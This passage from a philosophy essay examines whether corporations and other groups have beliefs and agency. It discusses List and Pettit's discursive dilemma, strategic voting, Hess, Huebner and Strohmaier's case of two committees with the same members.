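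List supports the claim about collectives with examples from social science. Economists model firms as rational actors, and he suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit their idea of a self-interested agent better than any human being does. Scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as players in a game. These examples show that such models are useful. Whether they are indispensable is harder to say, because economists also have theories that treat a firm as a web of contracts among managers, shareholders and workers, all pursuing their own aims, and not as a further agent. List regards the claim that the models are indispensable as partly empirical, so the success of such theories would count against it.

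Inferring that something really has a property because attributing it is indispensable for explanation assumes that we should look to our best scientific theories to find out what exists, just as physics gives us reason to believe in gravity. But scientists also find some falsehoods indispensable. An astronomer may treat a planet as a single point to calculate its orbit, without concluding that it has no size. The economist Milton Friedman made a similar point about firms in 1953. One can predict where leaves will grow on a tree by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get, and he thought this hypothesis was acceptable even though leaves don't seek anything. He thought economists could likewise treat firms as if they calculated the most profitable course, whether or not they do. An economist who agrees with Friedman can therefore use the theory of the firm without concluding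 that firms have beliefs.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* accepts that false ascriptions, like false theories, can have explanatory power. It still treats explanatory power as prima facie evidence that groups have beliefs, and List claims no more than that when he calls the justification provisional. He allows that there may be special reasons for doubt. There are such reasons in the astronomer's case, because we know from other evidence that planets have a size. In the case of the leaves, a botanist can explain the same pattern by how plants grow in response to light, without mentioning what leaves seek. To defeat the argument about Ford in either of these ways, a critic would need independent evidence that companies have no beliefs or a better explanation of what Ford does. The critic can't use the claim that beliefs require a brain as evidence, because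 that is the point in dispute.

Another objection is that a property may be indispensable only to people who know too little. If outsiders speak of what Ford wants merely because they can't find out what thousands of employees are thinking, their talk reflects their ignorance, not the nature of Ford. Dennett's example of the Martians and the stockbroker helps answer this. The broker could have placed the same order with other movements, and Ford could likewise have reached its discount through different people, at a different meeting, with different private motives. An observer who knew everything about the actual meeting but didn't see this would still be missing something.

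The same reasoning excludes many collectives. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are List's simplest case, since nobody explains anything by saying what they want as a group. An organised joint effort isn't enough to make a group an agent. When workers strike, or villagers cooperate to provide something for the whole village, List holds that the agents are still the individuals, even if they share an intention and all gain from the result.

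A firm can be an agent when a strike is not, even though strikers can be far more united than employees, because the strikers' unity concerns one goal in one set of circumstances. Strangers on a beach who form a chain into the water to save a drowning child act together, but if the child turns out to be a buoy, they have no way of taking up a new purpose as a group. A trade union, which List and Pettit do count as a group agent, can call off one strike, put its funds into a court case and start another strike two years later with a different membership. To forecast those changes, it helps to ask what the union wants, whereas for a single strike it is enough to ask what the workers want.

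### The car and its driver

The most damaging objection to Tollefsen is that people who think they are predicting Ford are really predicting its executives. Someone can raise this objection while accepting everything Dennett said about individuals. A driver can predict that the car ahead will stop at red lights, move off when they turn green, and slow down in heavy traffic. The driver doesn't conclude that the car knows what a red light means, because the prediction is really about the person driving it. More generally, if something distinct from a thing controls what it does, then whoever predicts the thing is interpreting whatever controls it. Executives set Ford's prices and military officers give the order to fire, and everyone already agrees that these people have beliefs.

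The person who predicted the discounts may have assumed that Ford's executives are ordinary executives, who want to keep their jobs and know that the company pays them to make money for it. You likewise predict what the driver in front will do by assuming an ordinary driver, though you know nothing about that driver. So although Tollefsen could answer that the predictor knew nothing about Ford's executives, this is not enough.

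A better answer is to compare how the car and the company would behave with different people in them. If the driver thinks that red means go, the car will run the lights. If Ford's head of pricing thinks that expensive petrol won't hurt sales of large vehicles, Ford will probably still discount them, a little late, once the dealers have complained and someone senior has seen the unsold stock. A decision structure of the kind French described can correct for the beliefs of any one executive, while a car has nothing that corrects for its driver. By this test, some companies are much more like cars than others. Ford itself was more like one in the 1920s, when Henry Ford kept the Model T in production for years while buyers turned to newer cars from General Motors.

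The sceptic can fall back on a belief that all the replacements would share, that they should do what the job requires. A captain who would rather hold fire may give the order because the rules of engagement demand it, and then the captain's commitment to the rules explains the gunfire. Tollefsen can reply that nobody could predict what this commitment will lead the captain to do without first working out what the rules require of the Navy, given what the Navy has learned. By contrast, people predict what a driver will do without working out what the car wants.

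This difference is real, but it may not prove much. The executor of an estate also acts on behalf of something else, and we predict what he will do by reading the will and asking what the estate requires. We don't infer that the estate has beliefs. An estate is much simpler than Ford, since it doesn't gather information or change its plans. Whether the comparison weakens Tollefsen's argument depends on whether Ford's gathering of information amounts to more than its employees finding things out.

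List and Pettit have a further reply, which is that the executives are part of the company, whereas the driver is not part of the car. Pauer-Studer explains that they reject both what they call the animation theory, on which a group has a life apart from its members, and the authorization theory, on which a group is an agent because its members have empowered a spokesperson to represent them. Their own view is that a group's attitudes and actions supervene on its members' contributions, meaning that the group cannot differ in what it believes or does unless those contributions differ. A person's behavior presumably depends on nerve cells in the same way, and nobody says that a woman who predicts her friend is really predicting the friend's nerve cells.

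We can apply the intentional stance to Ford's executives instead of to Ford, but we can't apply it to a friend's nerve cells instead of to the friend, because nerve cells have no beliefs. To fully answer a sceptic about corporate agency, List and Pettit therefore need companies that hold beliefs their members don't, which is why inconsistent votes matter so much to them.

### The argument from trust

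In *From Trust to Corporate Agency* (2026), Jonathan Tallant and Sareh Pouryousefi base their argument for corporate agency on trust rather than prediction. They observe that philosophical theories of trust generally require whoever is trusted to be a moral agent. Philosophers commonly separate trust from mere reliance. A person who relies on a shelf is annoyed if it collapses, but a friend who breaks a promise has let that person down. Tallant and Pouryousefi then consider evidence that people speak, behave and theorise as if they trust corporations. They take this to amount to a realist view of corporate moral agency, and they conceive of corporations as agents that emerge from individuals, rules and a complex internal organisation.

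An earlier article by the same two philosophers gives an example of such evidence. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's summary, it argues that people trust institutions as distinct from the individuals in them, citing as evidence people's anger at institutions and their readiness to hold them morally responsible.

If the argument works, it shows that companies are moral agents and not just systems with beliefs and goals, which is more than the Ford case shows. But it faces a dilemma about what trust requires. If trust requires only that the person who trusts believes the other party is a moral agent, then people can trust wholeheartedly and be wrong, as when savers trust a bank that a swindler has invented. If trust requires that the other party really be a moral agent, then we have to establish that corporations are moral agents before we can establish that people trust them,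 rather than merely rely on them with strong feelings.

Tallant and Pouryousefi could respond that a practice so widespread deserves the benefit of the doubt, as List gives it to successful theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar argument from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which seem to presuppose that the companies literally intended something. Strict liability weakens that example, since a court can make a company pay without settling what it intended. The parallel with List is also imperfect, because a forecast about Ford can turn out wrong, and anyone can check the record of such forecasts. It is much less clear what would show that people who trust a company, as distinct from its managers, are mistaken about what it is. A passenger who boarded the Herald trusting the company to see that the doors were shut would have been let down whether or not the company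 was an agent.

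## Whether a corporation's beliefs are more than its members' beliefs

Someone could know what every director of a company thinks and still be wrong about what the company thinks. List and Pettit base much of their case for group agents on this possibility. It arises because a group has to combine its members' opinions somehow, and the most obvious way to do this can produce contradictions.

### The discursive dilemma

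Suppose three directors of a shipping line, Ahmed, Byrne and Costa, are deciding whether to fit every ship's bridge with a light that warns when the bow doors are open. They agree that the lights are worth buying if and only if crews sometimes leave port with the doors open (p) and would heed a warning light (q). Ahmed believes both. Byrne knows that ships have sailed with open doors but thinks a busy crew would ignore a light. Costa thinks crews would heed a light but is sure they always shut the doors.

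| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Byrne | Yes | No | No |
| Costa | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, describes a general result that List and Pettit proved in 2002. When propositions are logically connected, no rule can meet all four conditions one might want it to meet. The rule would have to work whatever consistent opinions the members hold, give the group a complete and consistent set of views, count everyone's opinion equally, and settle every proposition in the same way, looking only at what members think of that proposition.

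So a group has to give something up. It could give up having a view on everything, by accepting or rejecting a claim only when a large majority agrees. With three propositions, requiring a majority of more than two-thirds guarantees consistency. On a board of three that means unanimity, and these directors don't all agree on any of the propositions, so the company would have no views. It could give Ahmed's opinion more weight, but it would then lose some of what the other two know. List and Pettit prefer to give up the requirement that the group settle each proposition based only on its members' opinions about that proposition.

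Under a premise-based procedure, the directors vote on p and on q, and the company accepts whatever follows. Both claims pass by two votes to one, so the company concludes "p and q" and buys the lights, although Byrne and Costa both think the lights are a waste of money.

Under a conclusion-based procedure, the directors vote only on whether the case for the lights holds, and the answer is no. The company then can't consistently accept both p and q, but the procedure leaves open which of them it rejects. This matters when another decision depends on one of them. If somebody proposes a daily drill for closing the doors, the company has no view on whether crews ever leave them open. For this reason Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, thinks that the premise-based procedure supports the idea of group agency more firmly. Pettit has also defended a less mechanical method, in which the members see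 that their votes conflict and talk until enough of them switch to remove the conflict.

Large companies often assign different premises of a decision to different departments, and can then reach a conclusion that nobody in those departments believes. Moen takes an example from Franz Dietrich and List in which the engineers have the final word on whether ships sail with open doors, and the finance department on whether that would justify refitting the fleet. The engineers believe that it happens but don't think it justifies a refit. The finance staff think it would justify a refit but don't believe it happens. The company accepts each department's view on its own question and concludes that it should refit the fleet.

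### How the members' views fix the company's

None of this conflicts with List and Pettit's claim that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions, meaning that the group's attitudes can't differ unless those contributions do. They add in *Group agency and supervenience* that a rational group's judgment on a proposition can't generally be a function of the members' judgments on that proposition alone. Instead, the members' judgments on all the propositions together determine the group's judgments on them.

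If a new director, Dunne, replaces Costa and agrees with Byrne about everything, two of the three directors still oppose buying the lights. But the board now accepts p by three votes to none and rejects q by two to one, so under the premise-based procedure it doesn't buy them. The two boards have the same opinions about the purchase but reach opposite decisions because their opinions about the premises differ.

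The procedure matters too, since the original board would have rejected the lights if it had voted on the conclusion. List and Pettit reply that a difference in procedure is also a difference in the members, because members who follow a different procedure are disposed to act differently, for example in how they count votes.

*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that the step from the dilemma to irreducible group agents is invalid. Anyone who has the nine individual opinions in the table and knows the procedure can work out what the company will do without mentioning a company belief. So the dilemma doesn't rule out prediction from the members, but it does show that asking what most directors think about the lights gives the wrong answer. Another shortcut is to ask what the company has accepted about doors and crews, which an insurer could learn from its safety policy without knowing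 how many directors it has.

### Voting for effect

Moen accepts the interpretivist test for agency but argues that groups often fail it. His objection starts with a group's members, who are agents themselves and may care more about what the group does than about whether its reasons are right.

Suppose that Byrne's bonus depends on keeping spending down. If all three directors vote honestly, the company buys the lights. Byrne has already voted against q, but her vote on p is decisive. If she falsely says that crews always shut the doors, p fails by two votes to one and the company doesn't buy the lights. Costa could have a similar reason to lie about q, perhaps because she wants the money for a new ship. Neither risks causing the purchase by lying, because an extra "no" on a premise can defeat it but never bring it about.

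Suppose that only Byrne lies. The company now holds that its crews always shut the doors, which Byrne and Ahmed both know to be false. An outsider who took the intentional stance would expect a competent shipping line to have noticed what its own ships were doing, and might well predict that it would buy the lights. That prediction would be wrong, whereas someone who asked what Byrne wanted and how the board counted votes would have predicted correctly. Moen concludes that in such cases the group fails the attitude-to-fact standard, and that we do better to model the individuals. He calls this switching to the physical stance, though it amounts to taking the intentional stance towards each member.

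One might answer that people lie too, and nobody denies that liars are agents. Moen replies that Byrne's lie conceals what she really believes, and that this belief and her bonus together explain what she said. We have no good reason to think that the company also secretly believes something other than what it says.

Moen's own example is a political party with three members. All three believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming, but two deny that this obliges the party to support cutting emissions. To be sure of defeating the policy, those two also vote against the claim about warming, so the party denies something that every member believes. They didn't need to lie. Anyone who accepts the claim about warming and rejects the policy must also reject the claim that links them, so if the two had voted honestly, the link would have failed and the policy with it. Moen grants that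 the lie may serve only as insurance, in case other members change their minds or are lying themselves, and says that it is a small sacrifice. It may be a larger one than he allows, because the members will have to defend the party's position in public.

The shipping case doesn't have this weakness, since Byrne's lie changes the outcome. But there the company contradicts only a majority of its directors, and one director sincerely believes what the company now says.

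List and Pettit knew that members might vote strategically. They show that members gain nothing by misreporting their judgments when the group treats each proposition independently and extra support for a proposition never turns the group against it. A vote on the premises can remove the incentive to misreport if members care only about getting the premises right, and a vote on the conclusion can do so if they care only about the conclusion. But members who care about the conclusion may have reason to vote dishonestly on the premises. List and Pettit suggest changing what members care about, for example through a culture that esteems honest judgment. Moen replies that this is an idealisation, although List and Pettit had said that their account should work for real people, who behave strategically when it suits them.

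The objection applies to groups that vote on connected claims, draw a conclusion from the results, and contain members who want a particular conclusion. Many committees and some courts are like this. *Collective Agency and Positive Political Theory* extends the argument to legislatures, parties and constituent assemblies, where members can also gain by controlling the agenda. The objection doesn't apply to a group whose members have no stake in the result, or to one that votes only on what to do, though that second group may lack the beliefs that would make it an agent. It also doesn't directly apply to a company in which a manager sets prices without a vote. Such companies have a related problem, since a manager who wants a bigger budget may exaggerate the demand for a product. But a company can check the manager's figures against its sales, and a board with access to the ships' logs could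 catch Byrne.

Moen also needs strategic voting to be common, but the argument shows only that members sometimes have a reason to do it. This matters because the intentional stance can tolerate a fair number of failed predictions. It also isn't clear that the party's denial of global warming is unpredictable at the level of the party. An outsider who knew that the party was hostile to climate policy might guess that it would also deny the science, just as one might guess this about a man who doesn't want to give up his car. Moen considers a similar case, a woman named Linda who rejects the evidence because she wants to keep consuming as she does. He says Linda differs from a party because she has no smaller agents inside her scheming to control what she believes. That is true, but if the denial is equally easy to predict in both cases, an interpretivist has to explain why the difference matters.

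Moen's later paper, *Groups as fictional agents* (2025), accepts that group agency can be a useful fiction but holds that the real agents are individuals. The strategic vote supports the first claim better than the second. It shows that someone who ignores the members will sometimes mispredict the group, but someone who ignores a friend's headache will sometimes mispredict the friend, who is still an agent.

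### What the company's belief adds

A sceptic can object even if every member of every group is honest. Dennett refused to count the lectern as a believer because treating it as one predicted nothing that people didn't already know, and the sceptic says the same of companies. To forecast what Ford will do, we have to make assumptions about the people who run it, such as what they know and want. We can already predict the discount from those assumptions, so adding that Ford believes petrol is expensive doesn't help. Likewise, we can predict the Navy's gunfire from what its officers believe about an approaching boat and about their orders.

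According to this objection, even if we really are interpreting the company, doing so explains nothing that its members' beliefs can't. Some evidence for this comes from the study of science. Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher who works on social groups, argued that we need to ascribe beliefs to scientific communities to explain why they are so stable and which lines of inquiry they ignore. Melinda Fagan later argued that the beliefs of individual scientists explain the same patterns just as well.

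The example of Ahmed, Byrne and Costa somewhat weakens the objection. A forecast based on what each of them thinks about the lights is wrong. To get the right one, the sceptic has to collect their opinions on p and q and apply the board's procedure, and the result is exactly what List and Pettit call the company's judgment. Even if this is only arithmetic on individual opinions, as the sceptic can say, the forecast still depends on the company's judgment. The objection is much stronger against a company whose chief executive decides everything, but List and Pettit don't count such a company as having a mind of its own.

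### Believing and accepting

"Belief" may be the wrong word for what corporations have. Many philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means adopting it as a basis for reasoning or action. During a trial, a barrister may accept that the client is innocent while privately doubting it. L. Jonathan Cohen described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and companies presumably feel nothing. Others have argued that beliefs respond only to evidence, whereas groups adopt views to suit their goals. Another argument is that nobody can believe something at will, but a board can adopt a view by passing a motion.

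This objection comes naturally in the case of a hiring committee. Half of its members want Baker and rank Chen last, and half want Chen and rank Baker last, but all of them would tolerate Abbott. After hours of argument they appoint Abbott. It seems odd to say the committee believes Abbott is the best candidate, since no member believes this and they chose Abbott only to end the meeting. It seems less odd to say they accepted Abbott.

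This is a particular problem for interpretivists, since behavior may not reveal whether an agent believes something or merely accepts it. If you know that a woman wants to go to the bank and you see her turn left, you can't tell whether she believes that the bank is on the left or has only accepted it for now. Ford would offer the same discount whether it believed that petrol prices would stay high or had only adopted this as a planning assumption. So even if treating Ford as an agent works well, the success may show only that Ford accepts things.

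Tollefsen has replied, following another philosopher, that whoever accepts a claim believes it at least to some degree. The barrister seems to be a counterexample. A better reply is that someone who merely accepts a claim usually relies on it only for some purposes. The barrister who argues for the client's innocence in court might still refuse to lend the client money. If a company assumed high petrol prices when setting discounts but not when designing new models or buying fuel, we'd have a reason to say that it accepted the assumption only for setting discounts. If it relied on the assumption everywhere, and dropped it when the evidence changed, it would be hard to say what its acceptance lacked that belief has, apart from a feeling.

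Byrne's company may have merely accepted, rather than believed, that crews always shut the doors, since it adopted the claim because of what followed from it. One might then say that it never held a false belief. That would weaken Moen's charge that strategic voting gives groups false beliefs, but it would also concede that groups don't always believe what they officially hold. This concession may matter little to the question of agency. List's definition requires states that represent how things are and guide action, and a claim that a company accepts and acts on could be such a state.

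### Hess and the charge of double counting

Kendy Hess, who defends a strong view of corporate agents, responds to the suspicion that a company's beliefs are just its members' beliefs. In *Re-bunking corporate agency*, Hess (2023) calls this the "charge of illusion" and argues that believers in corporate agency don't count the members' beliefs twice, once as theirs and again as the company's. Hess holds that a company is a material thing made up of its members, organised in a certain way. If every part of something is the same green, its color is just the color of the parts, but if the parts are several different greens, Hess suggests, the whole may have a shade that isn't simply their sum.

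In *Grounded Corporate Agents with Emergent+ Capacities*, Pankratz (2026) explains Hess's view that a corporation's members are united by a network of relationships, which constrains how they act and favors some ways of working and of justifying decisions. On this view, the structure embodies commitments about facts and values that no single member has to share. Pankratz adds that French, and List and Pettit, tend to focus on official procedures and neglect unwritten practice.

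Unwritten practice may matter more than votes in an ordinary firm. A shipping line might always promote captains who leave on time and never those who delay a sailing to check something. No policy would put punctuality above safety, and any director would deny holding that view. But a new captain would soon learn that the company prefers punctuality, and an outsider who predicted its behavior from that preference would do better than one who interviewed the directors.

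A sceptic can say that this is still a matter of what people do, since managers promote and captains notice. Hess can accept this, because on this view the company is made of those people. The two still disagree about whether a pattern in people's conduct that none of them endorses counts as the company's own preference. The predictive test supports Hess here, because the individuals' stated opinions would lead to the wrong prediction. But it doesn't rule out a subtler account of the individuals, which would attribute a fear of being late to each captain without referring to the company.

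### Beliefs that are in nobody's head

Almost everyone in this dispute assumes that a company's beliefs must come from its members in some way. Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2020) reject this assumption in *Hybrid collective intentionality*. They take one of their examples from Brian Epstein, who points out that the board of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority can decide on subway fares only after its parliamentarian, who isn't a member, has opened the session with a gavel. If the members agree on fares without knowing that the session never opened, the board hasn't made a decision, even though the members think the same things they would if it had.

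Organisations normally decide who their members are, so it is hard to save List and Pettit's thesis by counting the parliamentarian as a member. A second case is harder to reconcile with the thesis. A company keeps a law firm on retainer, and the lawyers take a complicated position on its behalf that nobody inside the company understands or even notices. Brouwer and colleagues think that this is still the company's position.

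Brouwer and colleagues describe "hybrid collectives", in which people and equipment together produce the group's attitudes. They imagine Uber installing sensors that signal when it starts to rain, so that the company can raise fares before demand rises. A sensor isn't an agent, but it gives the company evidence. If nobody notices the signal, Brouwer and colleagues find it more natural to say that Uber failed to act on evidence it had than that it never had the evidence.

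To decide what belongs to the company, they too appeal to an idealised interpreter. This interpreter sorts everything that goes on in and around the company into evidence, choices, beliefs and desires, in whatever way makes the company come out most rational, other things being equal. An airline employee who buys aircraft may have strong opinions on breakfast cereal, but they aren't part of the airline's evidence because they never affect what it does. The opinions of the head of in-flight catering on cereal are part of its evidence.

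This account gives interpreters so much freedom that, in looking for the most rational picture, they might make a badly run company seem cleverer than it is by ignoring the departments that don't fit. Brouwer and colleagues also require the interpretation to have other virtues, such as simplicity, but they leave open how to weigh these against rationality. Someone might also object that a sensor or a database is only a tool, like a notebook, and that beliefs arise when an employee reads it. Brouwer and colleagues reply that if a machine does work that a human employee could have done, and we would have counted the human's contribution as the company's, we need a reason to treat the machine's differently.

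Their most useful example is an electricity company that deals with its customers mainly through an automated system. If we ask what the company believes a particular customer owes, we have to look at the system, because no employee has a view. This is awkward for the claim that a company's beliefs add nothing once we understand its executives. We could know every employee's thoughts and still be unable to predict the figure on the customer's next bill. A sceptic can still call the figure a record and not a belief, but if it is too high, the company will demand money the customer doesn't owe, even if no employee has made a mistake about her account.

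## Whether outward behaviour is enough to settle what a group believes

To find out what the electricity company believed a customer owed, someone had to look inside its billing system. Dennett's method attributes beliefs without looking inside. The chess player in his example never opens the computer, and Tollefsen's forecaster never meets anyone from Ford. So it is unclear whether philosophers who apply the method to companies may use internal evidence, such as the billing system, or only outward behaviour, such as the bills a company sends.

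Interpretivists about groups have mostly held that a group's outward behaviour, including what it would do in circumstances that haven't arisen, settles what it believes. Functionalists hold that inner states count too, so two groups could behave alike and still believe different things.

### Inner states and their roles

Functionalists define the belief that it is raining as, roughly, the state that evidence of rain produces and that makes people carry umbrellas. This looks circular, because the belief has that effect only in people who want to stay dry, and the definition of that desire will mention beliefs about rain. Functionalists avoid the circularity with a method named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. They write out the whole theory of what beliefs and desires do, then replace every mental word with a variable. A small part of the result might read, "There are states x and y such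 that evidence of rain produces x, and x and y together make the thing carry an umbrella." Anything whose states fit the complete version has the belief and the desire.

A functionalist definition of belief doesn't mention neurons, so a company could fit it. In 1978, Ned Block imagined the population of China linked up to do the work of a brain, and used the example to argue against functionalism. In 1986, D. H. M. Brooks accepted that a city could be functionally equivalent to a brain.

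Suppose Ford starts selling electric vans. An interpretivist can say that Ford expects a profit from vans if crediting it with that expectation predicts what it does next. A functionalist also requires something inside Ford that plays the role of the expectation, such as a forecast that was based on the sales figures and led the board to vote as it did. Tollefsen denies that any such thing is needed, since she takes beliefs to be dispositions of the whole company. List and Pettit have described their own account as functionalist, but they agree with Tollefsen on this point, since they hold that an agent's performance should decide which attitudes we ascribe to it and that what the agent is made of gives at best indirect evidence about them.

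Bryce Huebner thinks outward behaviour is not enough to show that a group has a mind. According to Blomberg's 2014 review of Huebner's book *Macrocognition*, Huebner holds that a group has a mind only if people can make sense of its behaviour from the intentional stance and that behaviour comes from a network of connected subsystems, each of which does part of the computing.

Huebner's example is a navigation team that the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins watched at work on a US Navy ship in the 1980s. Near land, about five people fixed the ship's position every few minutes. Two of them each sighted a landmark through a telescopic instrument and reported its direction by telephone to a third, who logged both directions. Another drew the two lines of sight on a chart, and the point where they crossed marked the ship's position. Each step was simple. Huebner holds that the mark on the chart represents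 the ship's location as a result of everyone's work, and that no individual crew member represents it.

A sceptic will say that the person who drew the lines on the chart represents the ship's position by looking at them. Huebner replies that nobody's reading of the chart is the original source of its meaning, because people can read charts only by following shared standards for making and using them. Blomberg accepts that the lines represent the ship's position within the team, as a honeybee's dance represents a food source within the colony. But he doesn't think Huebner has shown that the lines mean to the team what they mean to the person who drew them.

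Brian Epstein is an unusual kind of functionalist. He thinks that whether a committee is an agent depends on the kind of group it is, not on features peculiar to that committee. In *The Ant Trap*, he also argues that social scientists are wrong to picture society as built out of people in the way that an ant colony is built out of ants. If he is right, someone could study both a company's conduct and the minds of its staff and still miss part of what makes it the company it is.

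### Where a company's outside begins

Dennett could contrast his view with Fodor's because everybody knows roughly where a person's inside is. What happens within the skull is inner mechanism, and the rest is behavior. A company has no boundary as clear as the skull, and neither Tollefsen nor List and Pettit say where its inner workings end and its behavior begins.

Interpretivists need some line between what counts as a company's outward behavior and what doesn't. If every meeting, memo and email counts, they are using the same evidence as functionalists, and the two sides have little left to disagree about. If nothing an individual does counts, a group made up only of people has no behavior.

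The philosopher David Strohmaier, who favours functionalism, proposes a way for interpretivists to separate a group's outward behaviour from its inner mechanism. Something a member does is outward behaviour of the group if and only if it engages with something outside the group. When a library team reshelves books, the group is behaving outwardly, because the books aren't part of the team. When its members argue about where a book belongs, they are engaging only with one another, so the argument is inner mechanism.

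He admits that "engages with" needs tightening. People who talk move the air and warm the room, and if that were enough, every private discussion would count as outward behavior. Brain activity also leaves traces in a scanner, but nobody calls that behavior. The test also doesn't separate what outsiders can see from what they can't. It counts a shipping line's confidential letter to its bank as outward behavior, but not a debate among its directors, even if a television crew films it.

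Strohmaier thinks that if nobody can draw a principled line between a group's outward behaviour and its inner workings, we should favour functionalism over interpretivism by default. But an interpretivist could perhaps reply that it doesn't matter where the line falls. They would then have to explain in what sense we can still understand a group without looking inside it.

### A puppet and a warming planet

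Critics accuse interpretivists who look only at behavior of overgeneration, meaning that their theory counts too many things as agents. Christopher Peacocke raised this objection against Dennett in 1983 with a story about a human body that has no brain. A computer on Mars calculates what the body should do and sends signals to a radio receiver that controls its nerves. The body walks, talks and shops like anyone else, so we can predict its behavior from the intentional stance as well as we can predict a normal person's. Peacocke concluded that Dennett's test counts the body as an agent when it is only a puppet.

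Bruno Mölder, another defender of interpretivism, answers that ordinary psychology doesn't apply to everything. We ordinarily take people to have beliefs and lecterns not to, and he thinks our everyday understanding of minds also excludes things with empty heads. This gives the right verdict on the puppet, but an interpreter can only know that a head is empty by looking inside it, so the verdict depends on the inside after all. Limiting beliefs to the sort of thing that everyday psychology takes seriously may also let a sceptic exclude Ford, since companies don't have heads.

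An interpretivist could say instead that Peacocke drew the agent's boundary in the wrong place. The body is predictable because of the computer, much as a car is predictable because of its driver, so the agent is the computer, or the computer and the body together. That answer seems better, but it works less well if the computer looks up each movement in an enormous table that somebody else compiled. The interpretivist must then either accept that a lookup table has beliefs or ask how the computer works.

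A company could be a puppet in a more ordinary way. It might have an office and a website and answer letters politely, while its owner dictates every word. From outside, it could pass for a small firm with opinions of its own.

In the other standard example, nobody controls the group's behaviour. One can roughly predict what humanity will do by supposing that it intends to warm the planet, since it keeps burning fuel. Yet humanity isn't an agent and has no such plan.

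List and Pettit's standards of rationality are supposed to exclude cases like humanity appearing to want a hotter planet. They require an agent's attitudes to follow the facts, fit together and lead to suitable action. Humanity also closes coal plants, so the standards do rule out that interpretation. But they don't easily rule out the interpretation that humanity wants cheap energy and doesn't much mind the warming. This explains closing coal plants wherever wind or solar power has become cheaper, along with much else that humanity does. Standards strict enough to exclude this interpretation too would also threaten to exclude real companies, where one department may be undoing another's work.

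Tollefsen adds a requirement from Davidson, that an agent must produce language that others can interpret. Humanity issues no statements, so it fails, while Ford passes easily. This sorts groups fairly well, but it doesn't rule out the puppet, which talks, or the one-man company, which writes letters. An interpreter also can't take a group's words at face value, because groups lie quite often, as a post on Oxford University Press's blog points out. The post argues against the view that a group believes whatever its members openly agree to let stand as its position, since they might agree on a lie.

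Huebner deals with these cases by asking where the behaviour comes from. He rejects crediting a group with a mind under three conditions. The first is that an organisation merely carries out the aims of a few powerful people, which excludes the one-man company. The second is that the group's behaviour arises from individuals following simple rules, as a traffic jam does. This may also exclude humanity, if warming is what happens when billions of people separately heat their homes and drive to work. The third is that the members already have the same kind of capacity as the group, and the group's computation is no more sophisticated than theirs.

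This last rule excludes more than puppets. Any of the three directors who voted on warning lights could have considered both premises and drawn the conclusion alone, so by Huebner's rule their board has no mind. The rule also excludes the courts and committees on which List and Pettit built their theory. Huebner also denies that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had a mind. The philosopher Carol Rovane had considered it a group agent because the scientists at Oak Ridge often deliberated from the point of view of the whole project, but Huebner thinks it existed to realise J. Robert Oppenheimer's goals.

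Wringe's *Macrocognition* (2015), another review of Huebner's book, questions this approach. Huebner treats mental states as things scientists posit to explain behavior, so he rejects any that add nothing to the explanation. But people may have concepts such as belief mainly to understand and deal with one another. Someone negotiating with the laboratory at Oak Ridge might sensibly have treated it as an agent, however much Oppenheimer's goals shaped how it ran. Wringe's point explains why the two sides seem to talk past each other. It doesn't help an interpretivist with the one-man company, though, because a supplier who had dealt with the company for years would surely want to know that it had only ever been one person.

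### Two committees and a coin

All these cases concern whether a group has a mind. Strohmaier devised a case in which nobody doubts that the groups are ordinary, rational and able to speak, but it is hard to say which of them intended what.

Strohmaier imagines a philosophy department that fills its committees by lot. It draws five names from an urn that holds the names of all its staff, puts them back and draws five for the next committee. By chance, the teaching committee and the public engagement committee end up with the same five members. The example stipulates that the committees consist only of these people, with no documents or budget as further parts. Whatever one committee outwardly does, the other therefore does too. When the five circulate a text about teaching methods, both committees have sent it.

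An interpreter can usually tell which committee has an intention. The email about teaching, for example, probably carries the teaching committee's signature. But suppose the teaching committee hides alarm clocks around the building to disrupt lectures as a prank, and the clocks carry no signature. Interpretivists still count what a group would do as well as what it does, and if the head of department threatened to sack everyone, the five members would presumably own up on behalf of the teaching committee.

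Strohmaier then offers a case that blocks this reply as well. The university's rules happen to let each committee dissolve itself or the other simply by intending to. At a joint session of the teaching and public engagement committees, one member announces that they will toss a coin. If it lands heads, each committee intends to end its own tenure. If it lands tails, each intends to end the other's. The coin lands heads, and both committees immediately cease to exist.

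An outsider sees that two committees have disappeared, and would have seen the same thing if the coin had landed tails. The outsider can't question the committees afterwards, because they no longer exist. Interrupting the session before the toss wouldn't help either, because nothing had yet settled which intentions the committees would form. Yet the five people in the room know that each committee meant to end itself.

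One might object that a coin isn't part of either committee, so tossing it is outward behaviour by Strohmaier's own test. He anticipates a similar objection and says the members could make the random choice in their heads. Even with a real coin, an outsider who saw it land heads but didn't hear the announcement would not know what heads meant.

Strohmaier considers four ways for an interpretivist to respond. The simplest is that there was only ever one group, which intended to stop being a committee twice over. But the teaching committee has duties that the public engagement committee lacks, and a single thing can't both have and lack the same duties. According to Pagano's *Functionalism, Pluralities, and Groups* (2023), philosophers widely accept that more than one group can have the same members at all the same times, and they have widely taken this as a reason to deny that a group is just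 its members.

There might also be no fact about which committee intended what. Dennett was prepared to say this about Ella, whom two good interpreters read differently. Strohmaier replies that the committees' case doesn't look indeterminate to the people who were there. They all heard the announcement, know how the coin landed, and would tell the same story. An interpretivist could insist that they know only which wording the meeting adopted. But groups normally form intentions by adopting a wording, so an interpretivist who says this will have trouble finding intentions in any committee.

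Much the same applies to denying that these committees ever had intentions. They aren't far-fetched like the puppet, they did nothing irrational, and they had many intelligible conversations with the rest of the university before the end. If an interpretivist's conditions exclude a university committee, they are unlikely to admit a multinational company, which is a much more complicated case.

The remaining response is to count the discussion at the joint session as outward behavior, so that the interpreter can hear the announcement. Strohmaier says this makes interpretivism uninteresting. An interpretivist who had misread a person's intentions couldn't correct the mistake by reclassifying their brain activity as behavior, and Tollefsen's forecast about Ford was interesting because it ignored what the president said to the other managers.

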